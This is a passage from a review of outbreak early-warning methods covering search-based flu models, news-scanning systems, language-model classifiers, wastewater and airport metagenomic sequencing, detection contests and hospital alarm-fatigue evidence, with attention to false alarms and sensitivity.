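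*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) presented a model that corrected three faults in Google Flu Trends. ARGO recalculates its formula every week from the previous two years of data, while Google kept its formula fixed during a season. It gives each of 100 search terms its own weight, where Google had merged all its terms into one measure, and a penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful terms to zero, leaving an average of 14 terms a week. ARGO also uses CDC's past figures, which Google had ignored.

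Yang and colleagues tested the model by comparing its errors with those of a simple method that repeats CDC's figure from the previous week. In the table, a value below 1 means the model had the smaller error.

| Method | 2009–2015 | 2009 pandemic | Winter 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 0.77 | 4.45 |
| CDC's last three weeks | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.19 |
| Both combined | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.28 |
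| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Over the whole period, Google Flu Trends was more than twice as far off as a method that uses no search data. Searches do contain useful information, since ARGO did better than any method based on CDC's reports alone. But Yang and colleagues ran ARGO on past data, and its reliability there is weak evidence of how it would perform after another change to the search engine.

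ARGO also underestimated flu in the first week of the 2009 pandemic, because the time of year pulled its estimate down towards the usual level. The error was gone a week later. This weakness matters for detecting biological attacks, because search models need years of official case counts for training, and a disease like inhalational anthrax has none. A model trained on flu could detect an attack only as an unexpected rise in searches for flu-like illness, and ARGO was least reliable when a rise was unexpected.

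### Early online warnings of COVID-19

Systems that read news and reports do not need such a history, and they picked up COVID-19 early. On 30 December 2019, internal notices from Wuhan's health authority about pneumonia of unknown cause leaked onto Chinese social media. Within about a day, several systems outside China had flagged them.

| System | How it works | First flag |
|---|---|---|
| HealthMap | Software collects and maps news reports automatically | Late on 30 December, US time, rated 3 out of 5 for seriousness |
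| ProMED | Volunteer experts check and comment on reports | Less than an hour later, with a longer post asking for information |
| BlueDot | A Canadian company combines automated reading with flight data for paying clients | 31 December |
| EIOS, WHO's platform | Software collects and tags items for analysts | 31 December, from ProMED's post |

HealthMap's automatic alert was the first of the four, but people had already noticed the outbreak, contrary to the popular account that AI spotted the pandemic first. A ProMED editor had started work on her own post hours earlier, after a contact sent her the social media discussion. EIOS picked up her post, which contained more information than HealthMap's alert. WHO's office in China also found a public statement by the Wuhan authority on 31 December, so WHO would have learned of the outbreak that day without EIOS. The next day, WHO asked China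 for information.

All these systems depended on doctors in Wuhan, who were the first to notice the unusual patients. Software brought news of the discovery to other countries sooner, perhaps by hours. It could not have shortened the weeks before that, when the first patients were ill and nobody had written about them.

HealthMap's rating illustrates the threshold problem. An analyst who read only items rated 4 or 5 would have missed the most important alert in the system's history. Reading everything rated 3 would have caught it, but the wasted effort depends on how many other alerts rated 3 that month came to nothing. Evidence on EPIWATCH and COVID-19 comes from researchers who searched old reports after the pandemic had begun, when they already knew which place and symptoms to look for. Such searches can find early traces but cannot show that an analyst would have picked them out at the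 time.

Broader evidence suggests that false alarms are common. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, a 2026 meta-analysis of event-based and syndromic systems, found high specificity, moderate sensitivity, a low positive predictive value and a heavy burden of false alerts. Bayes' rule predicts this combination for rare events. Results varied widely by disease and system, so the average is a poor guide to how any one platform performs.

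### Language models reading outbreak reports

Researchers usually report two figures for language models, precision and recall, which are other names for positive predictive value and sensitivity.

| Task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts from WHO's outbreak notices (one of four types of fact) | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Flagging scientific papers that describe Lassa fever outbreaks | 0.69 | 0.82 |
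| Flagging scientific papers that describe Zika outbreaks | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Counting the separate Zika outbreaks in those papers | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The first row comes from *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph extracted from the World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News* (Consoli et al., 2025), in which several models extracted disease names, countries, dates and case numbers from past notices. The result is for GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so current models would probably do better. But every notice describes an outbreak that WHO had already confirmed, so the test measures how well a model reads, not whether it can tell a real outbreak from a rumour.

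The other rows come from *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026). Here the system did have to separate relevant from irrelevant papers, and about a third of the papers it flagged for Lassa fever were irrelevant. It always got the country right, but only half of the more specific locations it gave were correct. That is a serious weakness in an alarm, because a health department needs to know which town to call.

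Precision would be far lower on a live news feed. If 30% of the Lassa papers described outbreaks (an invented figure), the system wrongly flagged about 16% of the rest. If only one item in 1,000 on a news feed described a new outbreak and the error rates stayed the same, about one flagged item in 190 would describe one, a precision of 0.5%.

These tests also share a problem that older software did not have. Language models are trained on text that probably includes WHO's notices and many of the papers. If a model were given a December 2019 report about pneumonia in Wuhan today, it would probably rate it extremely urgent, because its training text describes what happened next. HealthMap did not have that information when it gave the report a 3. High scores on past outbreaks may therefore reflect recall of those outbreaks more than an ability to judge new reports.

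The same doubt applies to *ARIES* (2026), a design with a manager agent that coordinates three others, which act as a medical scientist, a CDC data analyst and a WHO intelligence officer. According to haokaitseng, it was inspired by a classifier with 90.2% precision on data from COVID-19 and mpox, two of the most written-about outbreaks of recent years. ARIES is also meant to answer users' questions from material such as WHO and CDC publications. To the extent that it relies on official sources, it cannot warn of an outbreak before officials know about it.

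One way to avoid the memory problem is to test models on invented reports. *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics* did this for conjunctivitis, an eye infection, using social media posts generated from templates, with the probability, size, severity and cause of each imaginary outbreak fixed in advance. It also tested models on real posts. No model can have read the invented posts before, though posts made from templates are probably tidier and easier to classify than real ones. Researchers could plant such posts in a live feed, much as invented patients are planted in hospital data. They could also test a model only on events that happened after its training ended, or run it beside human analysts for a year and count every alert.

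*Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance* (Villanueva-Miranda, Xiao and Xie, 2025) reviews 67 studies and lists earlier detection and better prediction among the main benefits of AI. Its summary of the studies gives the technique, data, purpose and disease for each one, but not false alarms or whether a health department ever used the system. At least 20 of the 67 are themselves reviews, and one is an editorial, although the review's rules excluded editorials. The selection figures are also inconsistent, since removing 223 of 297 papers leaves 74, not 67. The review is good evidence that the field is active, but not that these systems work in live use.

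In the 2026 viewpoint *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases*, Yang, Shan and colleagues propose AI agents that would notice a weak signal in, say, social media, look for the same signal in wastewater or search data, and alert a person only when several sources agree. This could remove much of the usual trade-off between missed outbreaks and false alarms. If each of three sources catches 60% of outbreaks and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, an alert that needs at least two of them would catch 65% and give a false alarm 0.7% of the time. This calculation assumes that the sources err independently, but news coverage can raise all three at once. Yang, Shan and colleagues list circular reporting among the problems to solve, and their main example is a hypothetical outbreak.

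### The 2026 World Cup

A team of people did this kind of cross-checking during the men's football World Cup in the summer of 2026. In May, Georgetown University and the hospital group MedStar Health set up a Health Security Operations Center to watch for disease at team base camps and in the 16 host cities across the United States, Canada and Mexico. Its director, Rebecca Katz, had concluded that official preparations were falling short.

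*Why the U.S. Is Unprepared for a Potential Public Health Outbreak* (Sports Illustrated, 2026) reported that the centre drew on more than 30 partners, which supplied wastewater results, anonymised health records, hospital admissions data and a disaster-monitoring platform from the University of Hawaiʻi. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina contributed an analysis of social media. She also contributed a survey of about 2,500 people who were going to matches or lived within 30 miles of a stadium, according to *The public health team watching the World Cup* (Huang, 2026).

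The 22 people who worked at the centre held a call and sent out a report on disease risks each day. The centre had no federal funding and relied on research money, foundation grants and donated data, according to CIDRAP News' *Ad hoc organization relies on creativity, ‘scrappy’ funding to monitor public health* (2026). Katz estimated that it would need 10 to 12 people in quiet periods and 20 to 25 during a major event. These figures suggest that interpreting signals from one continent takes a sizeable team, even with automatic data feeds.

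The centre's best-known finding came from Seattle. Jetelina noticed an unusual number of people on Reddit complaining of stomach trouble. She told the centre's wastewater team, which found a large spike in adenovirus, a family of viruses, some of which cause stomach illness. The centre informed the state and local health departments, which investigated.

The match in Seattle between online complaints and wastewater data is a plausible success, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. If laboratories track 20 pathogens in a city's wastewater and each is elevated 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one is elevated in any given week. Someone who starts with online complaints and then checks the wastewater data will therefore often find an elevated pathogen. The Seattle match means more because adenovirus can cause the symptoms people described, which rules out most coincidences.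 Neither CIDRAP News nor Huang reports how many people were ill or whether the warning changed the outcome.

Georgetown University's *Health Security Operations Center* (2026) counts 68 briefings, 34 situation reports and more than 1,200 recipients, but not the signals the centre investigated or passed on, or how many proved real. Georgetown had earlier listed one key finding, that the United States recorded 335 more confirmed measles cases during the tournament. Doctors and laboratories produce that count by diagnosing patients, without help from online monitoring.

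The public record of the tournament suggests few serious threats. One of the centre's reports rated the overall health risk as low. According to slides from the Hospital Association of Southern California (HASC), the Los Angeles matches went smoothly, and heat and air quality were the main public health concerns. CDC (2026) ran a parallel operation, with a shared data dashboard and regular calls with the 11 American host sites. Neither the centre nor CDC published a count of alarms. Without a large outbreak, neither could show that its operation would have detected one.

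The centre's warnings may still have been useful, because the people receiving them could respond with small precautions. Ethan Booker, an emergency doctor at MedStar, told Huang that news of a disease nearby affects whether he wears a mask and whether a coughing patient goes back to the waiting room. He can reasonably take such steps on signals too weak to justify closing a stadium. The centre had no power to order measures of that kind.

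## Sequencing wastewater and air, and the algorithms that read the results

Wastewater supplied the second half of the Seattle finding, and it can give the first warning, because infected people shed viruses whether or not they see a doctor or complain online. Most wastewater laboratories use PCR, which finds only the pathogens they test for. Metagenomic sequencing can also detect previously unknown ones, but almost all the material it reads is harmless, and a dangerous virus may account for fewer than one fragment in ten million.

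### From a bottle of sewage to a list of reads

An automatic sampler at a treatment plant typically draws small amounts of incoming sewage over 24 hours and pools them. Laboratory staff concentrate the virus particles, break them open and extract the genetic material. Many viruses carry RNA instead of DNA, so an enzyme copies the RNA into DNA. The staff then cut the DNA into short pieces and attach synthetic tags that fix the pieces to the sequencing machine. The machine works out the order of the bases (A, C, G and T) in each piece and records it as a string of letters called a read. Software discards poor and duplicate reads and tries to identify the organism each remaining read came from.

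The same steps work on material from an air filter, but most published results come from wastewater.

*Metagenomics*, an article from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, compares PCR to searching a document for one word and sequencing to reading the whole document. PCR is cheaper and takes hours rather than days, but it fails when the DNA sequence it targets changes. An outbreak of a severe form of mpox began in September 2023 with a strain that had naturally lost the stretch of DNA the existing test targeted. Scientists identified the strain in January 2024, and the first validated PCR test for it appeared that August.

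PCR can also detect its target sequence in the wrong strain. Early wastewater tests for measles reacted to the weakened virus in the vaccine, which vaccinated people shed. When the laboratory reported a positive, health officials replied that it was "not actionable". Scientists later designed a PCR test that ignores the vaccine strain, but that took time. Sequencing shows which strain is present straight away. Alessandro Zulli, who wrote the article, spent years designing PCR tests and now works on sequencing. He expects the two methods to work together, with sequencing finding a new threat and a quickly designed PCR test tracking it.

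### How infections become reads, and what the reads cost

Human viruses make up only about one in 10,000 of the sequences from American sewage, according to *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren 2026). Most of the rest come from bacteria, many of which live in the sewer pipes and never passed through a person. Most of the viral sequences come from viruses that infect bacteria and plants.

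Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, worked out how many infections it takes to produce a visible signal. They collected 481 untargeted samples from four earlier studies, counted the reads from 11 human viruses, and estimated from health records how many local people had each infection at the time. For a virus like SARS-CoV-2, their key figure is RA(1%), the share of all reads that come from the virus in a week when 1% of the population catches it. At low infection rates the share rises in proportion, so:

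expected virus reads = total reads × RA(1%) × (percentage infected / 1%)

RA(1%) was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, or 240 reads per billion, in the northern California study, which had the strongest SARS-CoV-2 signal. Grimm and colleagues count a virus as detected once 100 of its reads have accumulated. Suppose a city of a million people sequences its sewage every week and wants to detect a new virus before 10,000 people (1%) have caught it. Reads accumulate from week to week, so the calculation depends only on the total share of people infected so far. The city must sequence 100 / (2.4 × 10⁻⁷), or a little over 400 million, reads a week. To detect the virus before 100 people (0.01%) have caught it, the city needs 100 times as many.

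| Study area and method | Reads a week to detect at 1% infected | Cost a year at 1% | Cost a year at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California, untargeted | 430 million | $144,000 | $2.0 million |
| Southern California, untargeted | 1.7 billion | $271,000 | $7.9 million |
| Ohio, untargeted | 260 billion | $11.8 million | over $1 billion |
| Northern California, enriched | 600 | $69,100 | $69,100 |
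| Southern California, enriched | 24 million | $101,000 | $287,000 |

In northern California the cost rises only about 14-fold when the number of reads rises 100-fold, because each sample has a fixed preparation cost and larger machines are cheaper per read. Norovirus, which people shed in large amounts in faeces, is much easier to find. With the southern California methods, detecting a similar virus at 0.01% would cost $141,000 a year.

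The gap between northern California and Ohio is about 600-fold for the same virus, after adjusting for the number of people infected. Grimm and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in sewers (rainwater, travel time, temperature) and laboratory methods. A network therefore has to measure its own sensitivity, preferably at each site, and can't rely on a figure from another study.

The enriched rows come from hybrid capture, which uses short DNA probes to pull chosen viruses out of the sample before sequencing. The panel in these studies covered about 40 respiratory viruses. After adjustment for infections, enrichment raised the share of SARS-CoV-2 reads 65-fold in one study and 750,000-fold in the other, and nobody knows why the two differ so much. Enrichment also shares part of PCR's limitation, since it mainly helps with viruses on the panel.

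These older samples also show how often shallow sequencing misses a common virus. During the pandemic years, untargeted sequencing found SARS-CoV-2 in 24% of the southern California samples and 71% of the northern ones. Enrichment raised those figures to 79% and 100%.

Laboratories now sequence much more deeply. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes CASPER, a network that collected 1,206 samples from 27 sites over two years, each sequenced to about a billion read pairs. If its methods gave the northern California yield, one such sample a week would detect a virus like SARS-CoV-2 when about 0.4% of the local population had caught it. CASPER's results follow the rise and fall of common respiratory viruses, but data from a single site can be noisy. In an 18-month weekly series described on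 PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, SARS-CoV-2 read counts explained less than half the variation in PCR measurements. The reviewer also thought that the price of a billion reads per sample might keep public health laboratories from adopting the method.

### Matching reads to known genomes

The simplest way to flag a threat is to compare each read with a library of known genomes. The analyst sets the alarm threshold by choosing a similarity cutoff, which decides how closely a read must match, and a minimum number of matching reads. The review *Sequencing the wastewater virome* (De Smedt, Cuypers and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual trade-off between false positives and misses.

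If one read in ten million wrongly matched a dangerous virus, a sample of a billion reads would contain 100 false matches, as many as Grimm and colleagues require for a detection. False matches usually have a biological or clerical cause. They rarely arise by chance, because two random strings of 30 bases agree about once in 10¹⁸ comparisons.

The most familiar problem is shared sequences, which also caused BioWatch's near-neighbour alarms. Sequencing can distinguish related organisms better than PCR, but only with enough reads. Suppose a harmless bacterium is identical to a dangerous one over 95% of its genome. If the sample yields ten reads from it, there is a 60% chance that all ten fall in the shared part, in which case the software cannot tell the two apart. With 100 reads the chance is 0.6%. So the faint signals that would give early warning are also the most likely to be ambiguous.

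Laboratories are another source. Researchers use modified pieces of HIV and related viruses to carry genes into cells, and Grimm and colleagues could not rule out that some of their HIV reads came from these tools. Stray DNA from one sample can also carry over into the next. Running blank samples through the same process helps catch this, although the choice of blank affects what counts as a signal.

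Vaccines cause a third kind of false match. In November 2025, CASPER found mumps virus at a site downstream from an international airport. The sequence differed from circulating strains and from the vaccine used in the United States, but exactly matched a vaccine strain used abroad. SecureBio (2026), whose detection group is part of CASPER, concluded that the virus probably came from a recently vaccinated traveller. A general PCR test for mumps could not have distinguished the vaccine strain from a circulating one.

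The reference library can also cause errors. According to De Smedt and colleagues, small, carefully checked databases lack many of the viruses found in sewage, while large ones contain more mislabelled entries. Joining overlapping reads into longer sequences before comparing them makes identification more reliable, but a rare virus may not yield enough reads to join.

### Watching for unexpected growth

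Software can also track every sequence in wastewater from week to week and flag those that keep increasing, as sequences from an epidemic would and most others would not. Growth detection is attractive for finding an entirely new pathogen because the analyst doesn't need to know what the sequence is.

Tracking many sequences at once can produce many false alarms. Suppose software tracks a million sequences, and ordinary fluctuation makes one in ten double in a given week. If weeks were independent, about 1,000 harmless sequences would double three weeks in a row. Requiring six weeks of doubling would reduce that to about one, but an epidemic doubling every week would by then be eight times as large as it was after three. As in Stoto's three-way trade-off, reducing false alarms delays detection.

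The problem is worse in practice because real fluctuations are not independent. Rain, temperature, a change in diet or a new factory discharge can raise many sequences together for weeks. Seasonal viruses also grow exponentially, and correctly flagging them does not help detect an attack. In the series described on PREreview, influenza C, which is usually mild, was the dominant influenza virus in the winter of 2023–24, and hepatitis A surged briefly.

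A change in laboratory methods can also look like growth. De Smedt and colleagues cite an experiment in which different ways of concentrating the same wastewater produced distinct sets of RNA viruses. CDC's *Assessing the Concurrence of Pathogen Detection in the National Wastewater Surveillance System*, presented in April 2026, compared sites where more than one programme tests the wastewater, because differences in method might produce different signals. Published false alarm rates for growth detection in daily use are hard to find, though they would be the most useful figures for a health department deciding whether to rely on it.

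### Classifying unfamiliar sequences

Many reads match nothing in any database. Virologists call the viral ones "viral dark matter", and they could include a new pathogen. Machine learning tools such as DeepVirFinder and VIBRANT learn features that distinguish viral sequences from others, then predict whether an unfamiliar sequence is viral. De Smedt and colleagues report that such tools have improved the identification of viral sequences.

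Sewage is full of harmless viruses, so after identifying a sequence as viral, analysts need to determine whether the virus infects people. Most software for predicting a virus's host is designed for viruses that infect bacteria and other microbes. According to De Smedt and colleagues, the equivalent tools for human viruses are underdeveloped. The typical false alarm is therefore a harmless organism that nobody has catalogued.

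A rough calculation shows how much work false flags could create. *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses* (Child, Airey and colleagues, 2023) reports that fewer than 0.6% of reads could be assigned to viruses, which would be at most 6 million in a sample of a billion reads. If a tenth of those were unfamiliar and a classifier wrongly called one in 1,000 of the unfamiliar reads dangerous, each sample would produce up to 600 false flags. Thirty sites sampled weekly would produce up to 18,000 a week.

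SecureBio now uses general-purpose AI models for part of this work. Its software flags a small fraction of reads for human review, but as the volume of data grew, reviewers risked falling behind. The models now receive the flagged reads with notes on each, a set of written criteria and access to BLAST, a standard tool for searching sequence databases. They decide the clear-cut cases, which has reduced human review by about 80%.

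The 80% figure measures saved labour, not accuracy. SecureBio's update does not give the number of real signals the models dismissed, and real signals are so rare that finding out might take years. By the rule of three, showing that the models wrongly dismiss fewer than 1% of true threats would take about 300 test cases without an error. SecureBio could create these cases by mixing unmarked reads from known pathogens into the queue.

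Grimm proposes a more ambitious design in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, an essay arguing for a national system. A model trained on months of local data would pick out a few hundred unusual reads a day. Another would predict the shape of the protein each read encodes, and an AI agent would investigate and pass on anything suspicious. His example is a sequence that matches no known pathogen but whose predicted protein resembles the one influenza uses to enter cells. Proteins often keep their shape while their genes change, so this could detect distant relatives of known pathogens that ordinary sequence matching misses. But an unknown influenza virus from a duck would set off the same alert, and someone would still have to decide whether it threatened people.

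### What wastewater monitoring has found

The best-known American success of wastewater surveillance also involved a missed signal. In the summer of 2022, doctors diagnosed paralytic polio in an unvaccinated man from Rockland County, north of New York City. Laboratories then tested sewage that health departments had collected to monitor COVID-19 and found related poliovirus in several counties, including in samples from before he fell ill. Fewer than one in a hundred polio infections causes paralysis, so the sewage revealed spread that clinics could not detect. But the first alarm came from a patient, because nobody had been testing the samples for polio.

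The virus descended from the weakened strain in the oral vaccine, which the United States stopped using in 2000. Because a PCR test for poliovirus can also react to harmless vaccine virus from a traveller, scientists had to sequence the virus to see how far it had drifted from the vaccine. Germany had a clearer case in November 2025, when wastewater contained wild poliovirus related to a sample from Afghanistan, though no one in Germany had been diagnosed with polio. In both cases, laboratories were looking specifically for polio, so neither is evidence that untargeted sequencing would have detected the virus.

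Untargeted sequencing has also detected measles. *Detection of a Single Measles Infection Using Untargeted Ultra-Deep Metagenomic Sequencing* (Poretsky, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) reports 43 measles reads among more than 900 million in a sample from 14 September 2025, taken at a treatment plant serving over a million people in Cook County, Illinois. A child in the area had fallen ill two days earlier, and the reads shared mutations with the virus from that patient. Officials found no other cases.

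This detection was remarkably sensitive and probably lucky. If measles behaved like SARS-CoV-2 in the northern California data, one infection in a million people would produce about 0.02 reads in a sample that size, so the 43 reads found were some 2,000 times more than expected. Measles patients may shed far more virus, and laboratory methods have improved. The sampler may also have caught an unusually rich portion of sewage. Samples from 7, 10 and 21 September were negative by PCR, and the positive sample gave only two positive reactions. Some of the 43 reads may be copies of the same fragment, since eight of them shared an apparent error near their ends.

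The sequencing data arrived 19 days after sampling. The health department was already dealing with the patient by then, so the result changed nothing. CASPER has since cut its best time to seven days, for a measles detection in March 2026, and SecureBio thinks five days is achievable and three possible with much more money. By March the network had detected measles 21 times. SecureBio says that measuring sensitivity, or the detection rate, would also require counting the monitored areas that had measles cases but no detection. The current measles outbreaks offer an unusually good chance to collect that data.

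Influenza H5N1 is a harder signal to interpret. It appeared in sewage in the spring of 2024, while it was spreading among American dairy cattle. Milk from infected cows contains large amounts of virus, and dairies and milk plants can discharge waste milk into the sewers. Wild birds may contribute too. In California, researchers repeatedly found H5N1 at three wastewater sites while human cases remained rare statewide. The sewage sequences resembled those from cows and birds.

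That resemblance makes milk a likely explanation but doesn't exclude people, because the human patients had also caught the cattle strain. An analyst could look for cattle DNA in the sequencing data, which PCR for influenza would not show. A large amount would support the milk explanation without proving that nobody was infected. The useful next steps for a health department are to ask dairies about their discharges and test workers. The H5N1 signal was a correct detection of a dangerous virus and a useful warning for farms, but a false alarm for human spread.

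In the summer of 2025, PCR detected influenza A at winter levels in one area's wastewater, without any rise in patients. PCR tests for five subtypes were negative. Zulli writes that sequencing traced the signal to an unusual subtype outside the standard set, and that his team informed the local health department.

The clearest example of wastewater monitoring leading to a response comes from a university campus. De Smedt and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Holland and others, who used enriched sequencing and found a surge of adenovirus in campus wastewater. The surge prompted doctors to test students, and the tests confirmed an outbreak of virus that shared mutations with the virus in the sewage. The campus population was small and easy to reach, which makes a response easier than in a city.

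### Aircraft and airports

A new pathogen from abroad usually arrives with a traveller. The National Academies' *Increasing the Utility of Wastewater-based Disease Surveillance for Public Health Action* (2024) identified airports with many international passengers as promising places for routine monitoring. Sampling each plane is expensive, but airports empty the toilets of many flights into a few machines that process the waste before it enters the sewer. An automatic sampler connected to one of these machines can collect a pooled sample from a day's flights.

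McLaren and his colleagues compared aircraft wastewater with sewage from the treatment plant serving the same metropolitan area. All ten groups of human viruses they examined made up a larger share of the reads from aircraft, with a median increase of 13-fold and a range of 5.5 to 120. Aircraft waste doesn't pass through miles of pipes lined with bacteria, and the planes' cold tanks and disinfectant may also slow bacterial growth. McLaren estimates that when one person in 1,000 has SARS-CoV-2, detecting it takes about $1,000 of sequencing per sample of city sewage and $75 per aircraft sample.

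Those figures assume that an infected person has contributed to the sample. Suppose a day's aircraft sample contains waste from 5,000 people, and one traveller in 10,000 is infected. There is a 61% chance that the sample contains no infected person's waste, in which case sequencing cannot detect the virus. At the same infection rate, the sewage of a million residents would include waste from about 100 infected people. A virus is therefore easier to detect in an aircraft sample if it is present, but it is less likely to be present. McLaren acknowledges this trade-off and says its overall effect on sensitivity is unknown. The comparison also rests on four days of samples from one airport in December 2023.

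In his proposal for a national programme, Grimm uses simulations to estimate how the whole system would perform. Pooled aircraft wastewater at six airports would cost $10 million a year and detect a pathogen before 0.04% of travellers had been infected. Nasal swabs from volunteers at 20 airports would cost $44 million and detect a new respiratory pathogen before 0.015% had been. Swabs avoid the sewage problem because most of what they collect comes from the person. SecureBio, which has used this approach in Boston, had collected more than 16,000 swabs there by March 2026. Grimm's detection figures are predictions, and no airport has yet tested them against a real new pathogen.

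### Sampling compared with wearables and symptom reports

Sequencing competes for money with other ways of detecting an unknown disease. In *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, a RAND study, Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026) simulated three ways of deciding when to sequence. The "syndromic" strategy sequences when people have symptoms. The "wearable" strategy sequences when body sensors detect a change, which may happen before the wearer feels ill. The "environmental" strategy samples continuously, and more intensively when event-based surveillance gives reason for concern.

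In the main scenario, which modeled the original SARS-CoV-2 in a deployed military population, environmental sampling improved detection most, followed by wearables. Both performed less well relative to symptom reports when the disease spread very easily, when few infected people lacked symptoms, or when people became infectious soon after infection. This makes sense because environmental sampling gives earlier warning by detecting virus from people who haven't reported being ill. If nearly everyone infected falls ill and the disease moves fast, patients appear almost as soon as the sequencing results.

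The ranking may not hold in a city. A military base is compact and its members can be told to wear sensors and report symptoms, whereas a health department has to rely on volunteers. The results also depend on assumed sensitivities, and Grimm and colleagues found that sensitivity varied by orders of magnitude between sewage studies. Demarsh and colleagues say the real performance of sequencing is very uncertain and recommend a limited deployment to measure it. They expect a real programme to combine the strategies.

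### The contests of 2026

Two American agencies have offered prizes to improve the software. One of them, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched its Bio-Attribution Challenge in March 2026, with $180,000 in prizes over two rounds. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory prepared the data to resemble complex environmental samples, and contestants handled no real pathogens. According to DARPA's *Bio-attribution Challenge*, the software ran in a secure, government-controlled environment.

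The first round tested detection. Rice University's *Rice computer scientists race ahead in pathogen-detection DARPA challenge* reports that teams had eight hours to scan 250 terabytes for traces of known pathogens, sometimes a single viral sequence among 10 to 100 million short reads. The Rice team assembled its reference database in about a week and finished second. DARPA ranked eight entries and listed five as unscorable. One of those five teams came second in the next round, so an unscorable entry did not necessarily mean a poor method.

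In the second round, teams had 24 hours to process 600 to 800 terabytes and combine sequences with times and places to find signs of a release or of engineering. Eight teams finished. DARPA's *Bio-Attribution Challenge yields tools to define biothreat origins at speed, scale* (2026) quotes an official who credits the best methods with "orders of magnitude improvements over current tools", but gives no sensitivity or false alarm rate. The precision prize went to the results closest to the true values and the accuracy prize to the most reproducible ones, which reverses the usual scientific meanings, and neither prize shows what share of a tool's alarms were real.

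Yandell reported in *Complaints About Government Contest* that participants in an earlier Pentagon contest, which offered a $1 million prize for identifying species in raw DNA data, complained that the rules and scoring encouraged manipulation.

The speed of the 2026 entries is still an advance. CASPER's two years of data total 358 trillion bases, or about 700 terabytes at two bytes per base (one for the letter and one for its quality score). The second-round teams processed roughly that much in a day. Computing should therefore not be the main cause of delay for a network of CASPER's present size. Shipping, laboratory work and sequencing take up most of the week or more between a sample and a warning.

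The DHS contest has a harder aim. *Ready, Set...ID the Biothreat Challenge* (2026) calls for AI algorithms that detect known, novel and unknown threats in environmental data by recognising features common to biological threats. The eight finalists announced in November include companies, two other universities and a Rice group with the same leader as in the DARPA contest. They are now developing and demonstrating their software, and up to three will go on to a final stage with a grand prize of up to $450,000, according to Newsroom America. DHS has published no performance results, so the contest does not yet show how well such algorithms work.

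Curated data can make an algorithm look more accurate than it would be in daily monitoring, for two reasons. First, contest organisers know what they put in the data, while real samples contain uncatalogued organisms and contamination and are affected by rain. Second, threats are much more common in contests than in real life. A tool that wrongly flags 2% of clean samples could do very well in a contest, but on 30 sites sampled weekly it would raise about 31 false alarms a year, and quite possibly no true ones.

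A better test would adapt the method researchers use with hospital data by adding simulated pathogen reads to live sequencing data without telling the analysts when. It would measure false alarms under real conditions, including changes in sewage and weather and the laboratory's own mistakes. It would not test the steps before sequencing, from the infected person to DNA extraction. Researchers can use the measles cases to test those steps, since health departments know where many of the patients live and when they fell ill.

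## Surveys, interviews and case reports on alarm fatigue

The experiments and contests described so far end when a system raises an alarm. Whether anyone acts on it depends partly on how earlier alarms turned out. Almost all measurements of alarm fatigue, the weaker response that follows many false alarms, come from hospitals, psychology laboratories and weather warnings. The evidence from biosurveillance is mostly case reports and opinions.

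### Distrust and overload

*Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 publications, many of which never define alarm fatigue. It proposes a definition in which frequent or non-actionable alarms (those that call for no response) lead to sensory overload, emotional strain and a gradual loss of responsiveness. The definition combines two mechanisms that have different remedies.

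Learned distrust, often called the cry-wolf effect, develops as people notice how often alarms prove true and adjust their response. It therefore depends on the alarms' positive predictive value and can develop even if alarms are infrequent. Overload occurs when staff get more alarms than they have time to check. It depends on the total number of alarms, whether true or false. A department with one false alarm a month could become distrustful without being busy, and more staff would not help. A department with 100 alarms a day, half of them real, could trust its system and still leave most alarms unchecked, which more staff would help fix.

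Most research cannot separate the two mechanisms. Michels and colleagues found that studies usually measured alarm fatigue with a questionnaire in which nurses rate their own reactions, while six studies used observation or direct measurement. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, alarm fatigue has no agreed measure, and it is unknown how strongly it is linked to the number of alarms.

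### Hospital monitors

The largest count comes from *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014), which reports 2,558,760 alarms from 461 adults in five intensive care units at a San Francisco medical center over 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the abnormal heart rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% false. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

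Drew and colleagues also describe a death that received press attention in 2010. A patient's monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed, but they inferred this from the fact that the nurses did not remember the alarms.

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* provides better evidence on behaviour, using cameras in 40 patients' rooms at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. In intensive care, 76% of alarms correctly described the patient's condition, but only 13% needed action. On a general ward, the figures were 39% and 1%. The researchers timed nurses' responses to potentially critical alarms that went off when no clinician was in the room, and compared these times with the number of non-actionable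 alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Unit and earlier non-actionable alarms | Half answered within | Three quarters answered within | Nine in ten answered within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 18.6 minutes |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes | 32.0 minutes |
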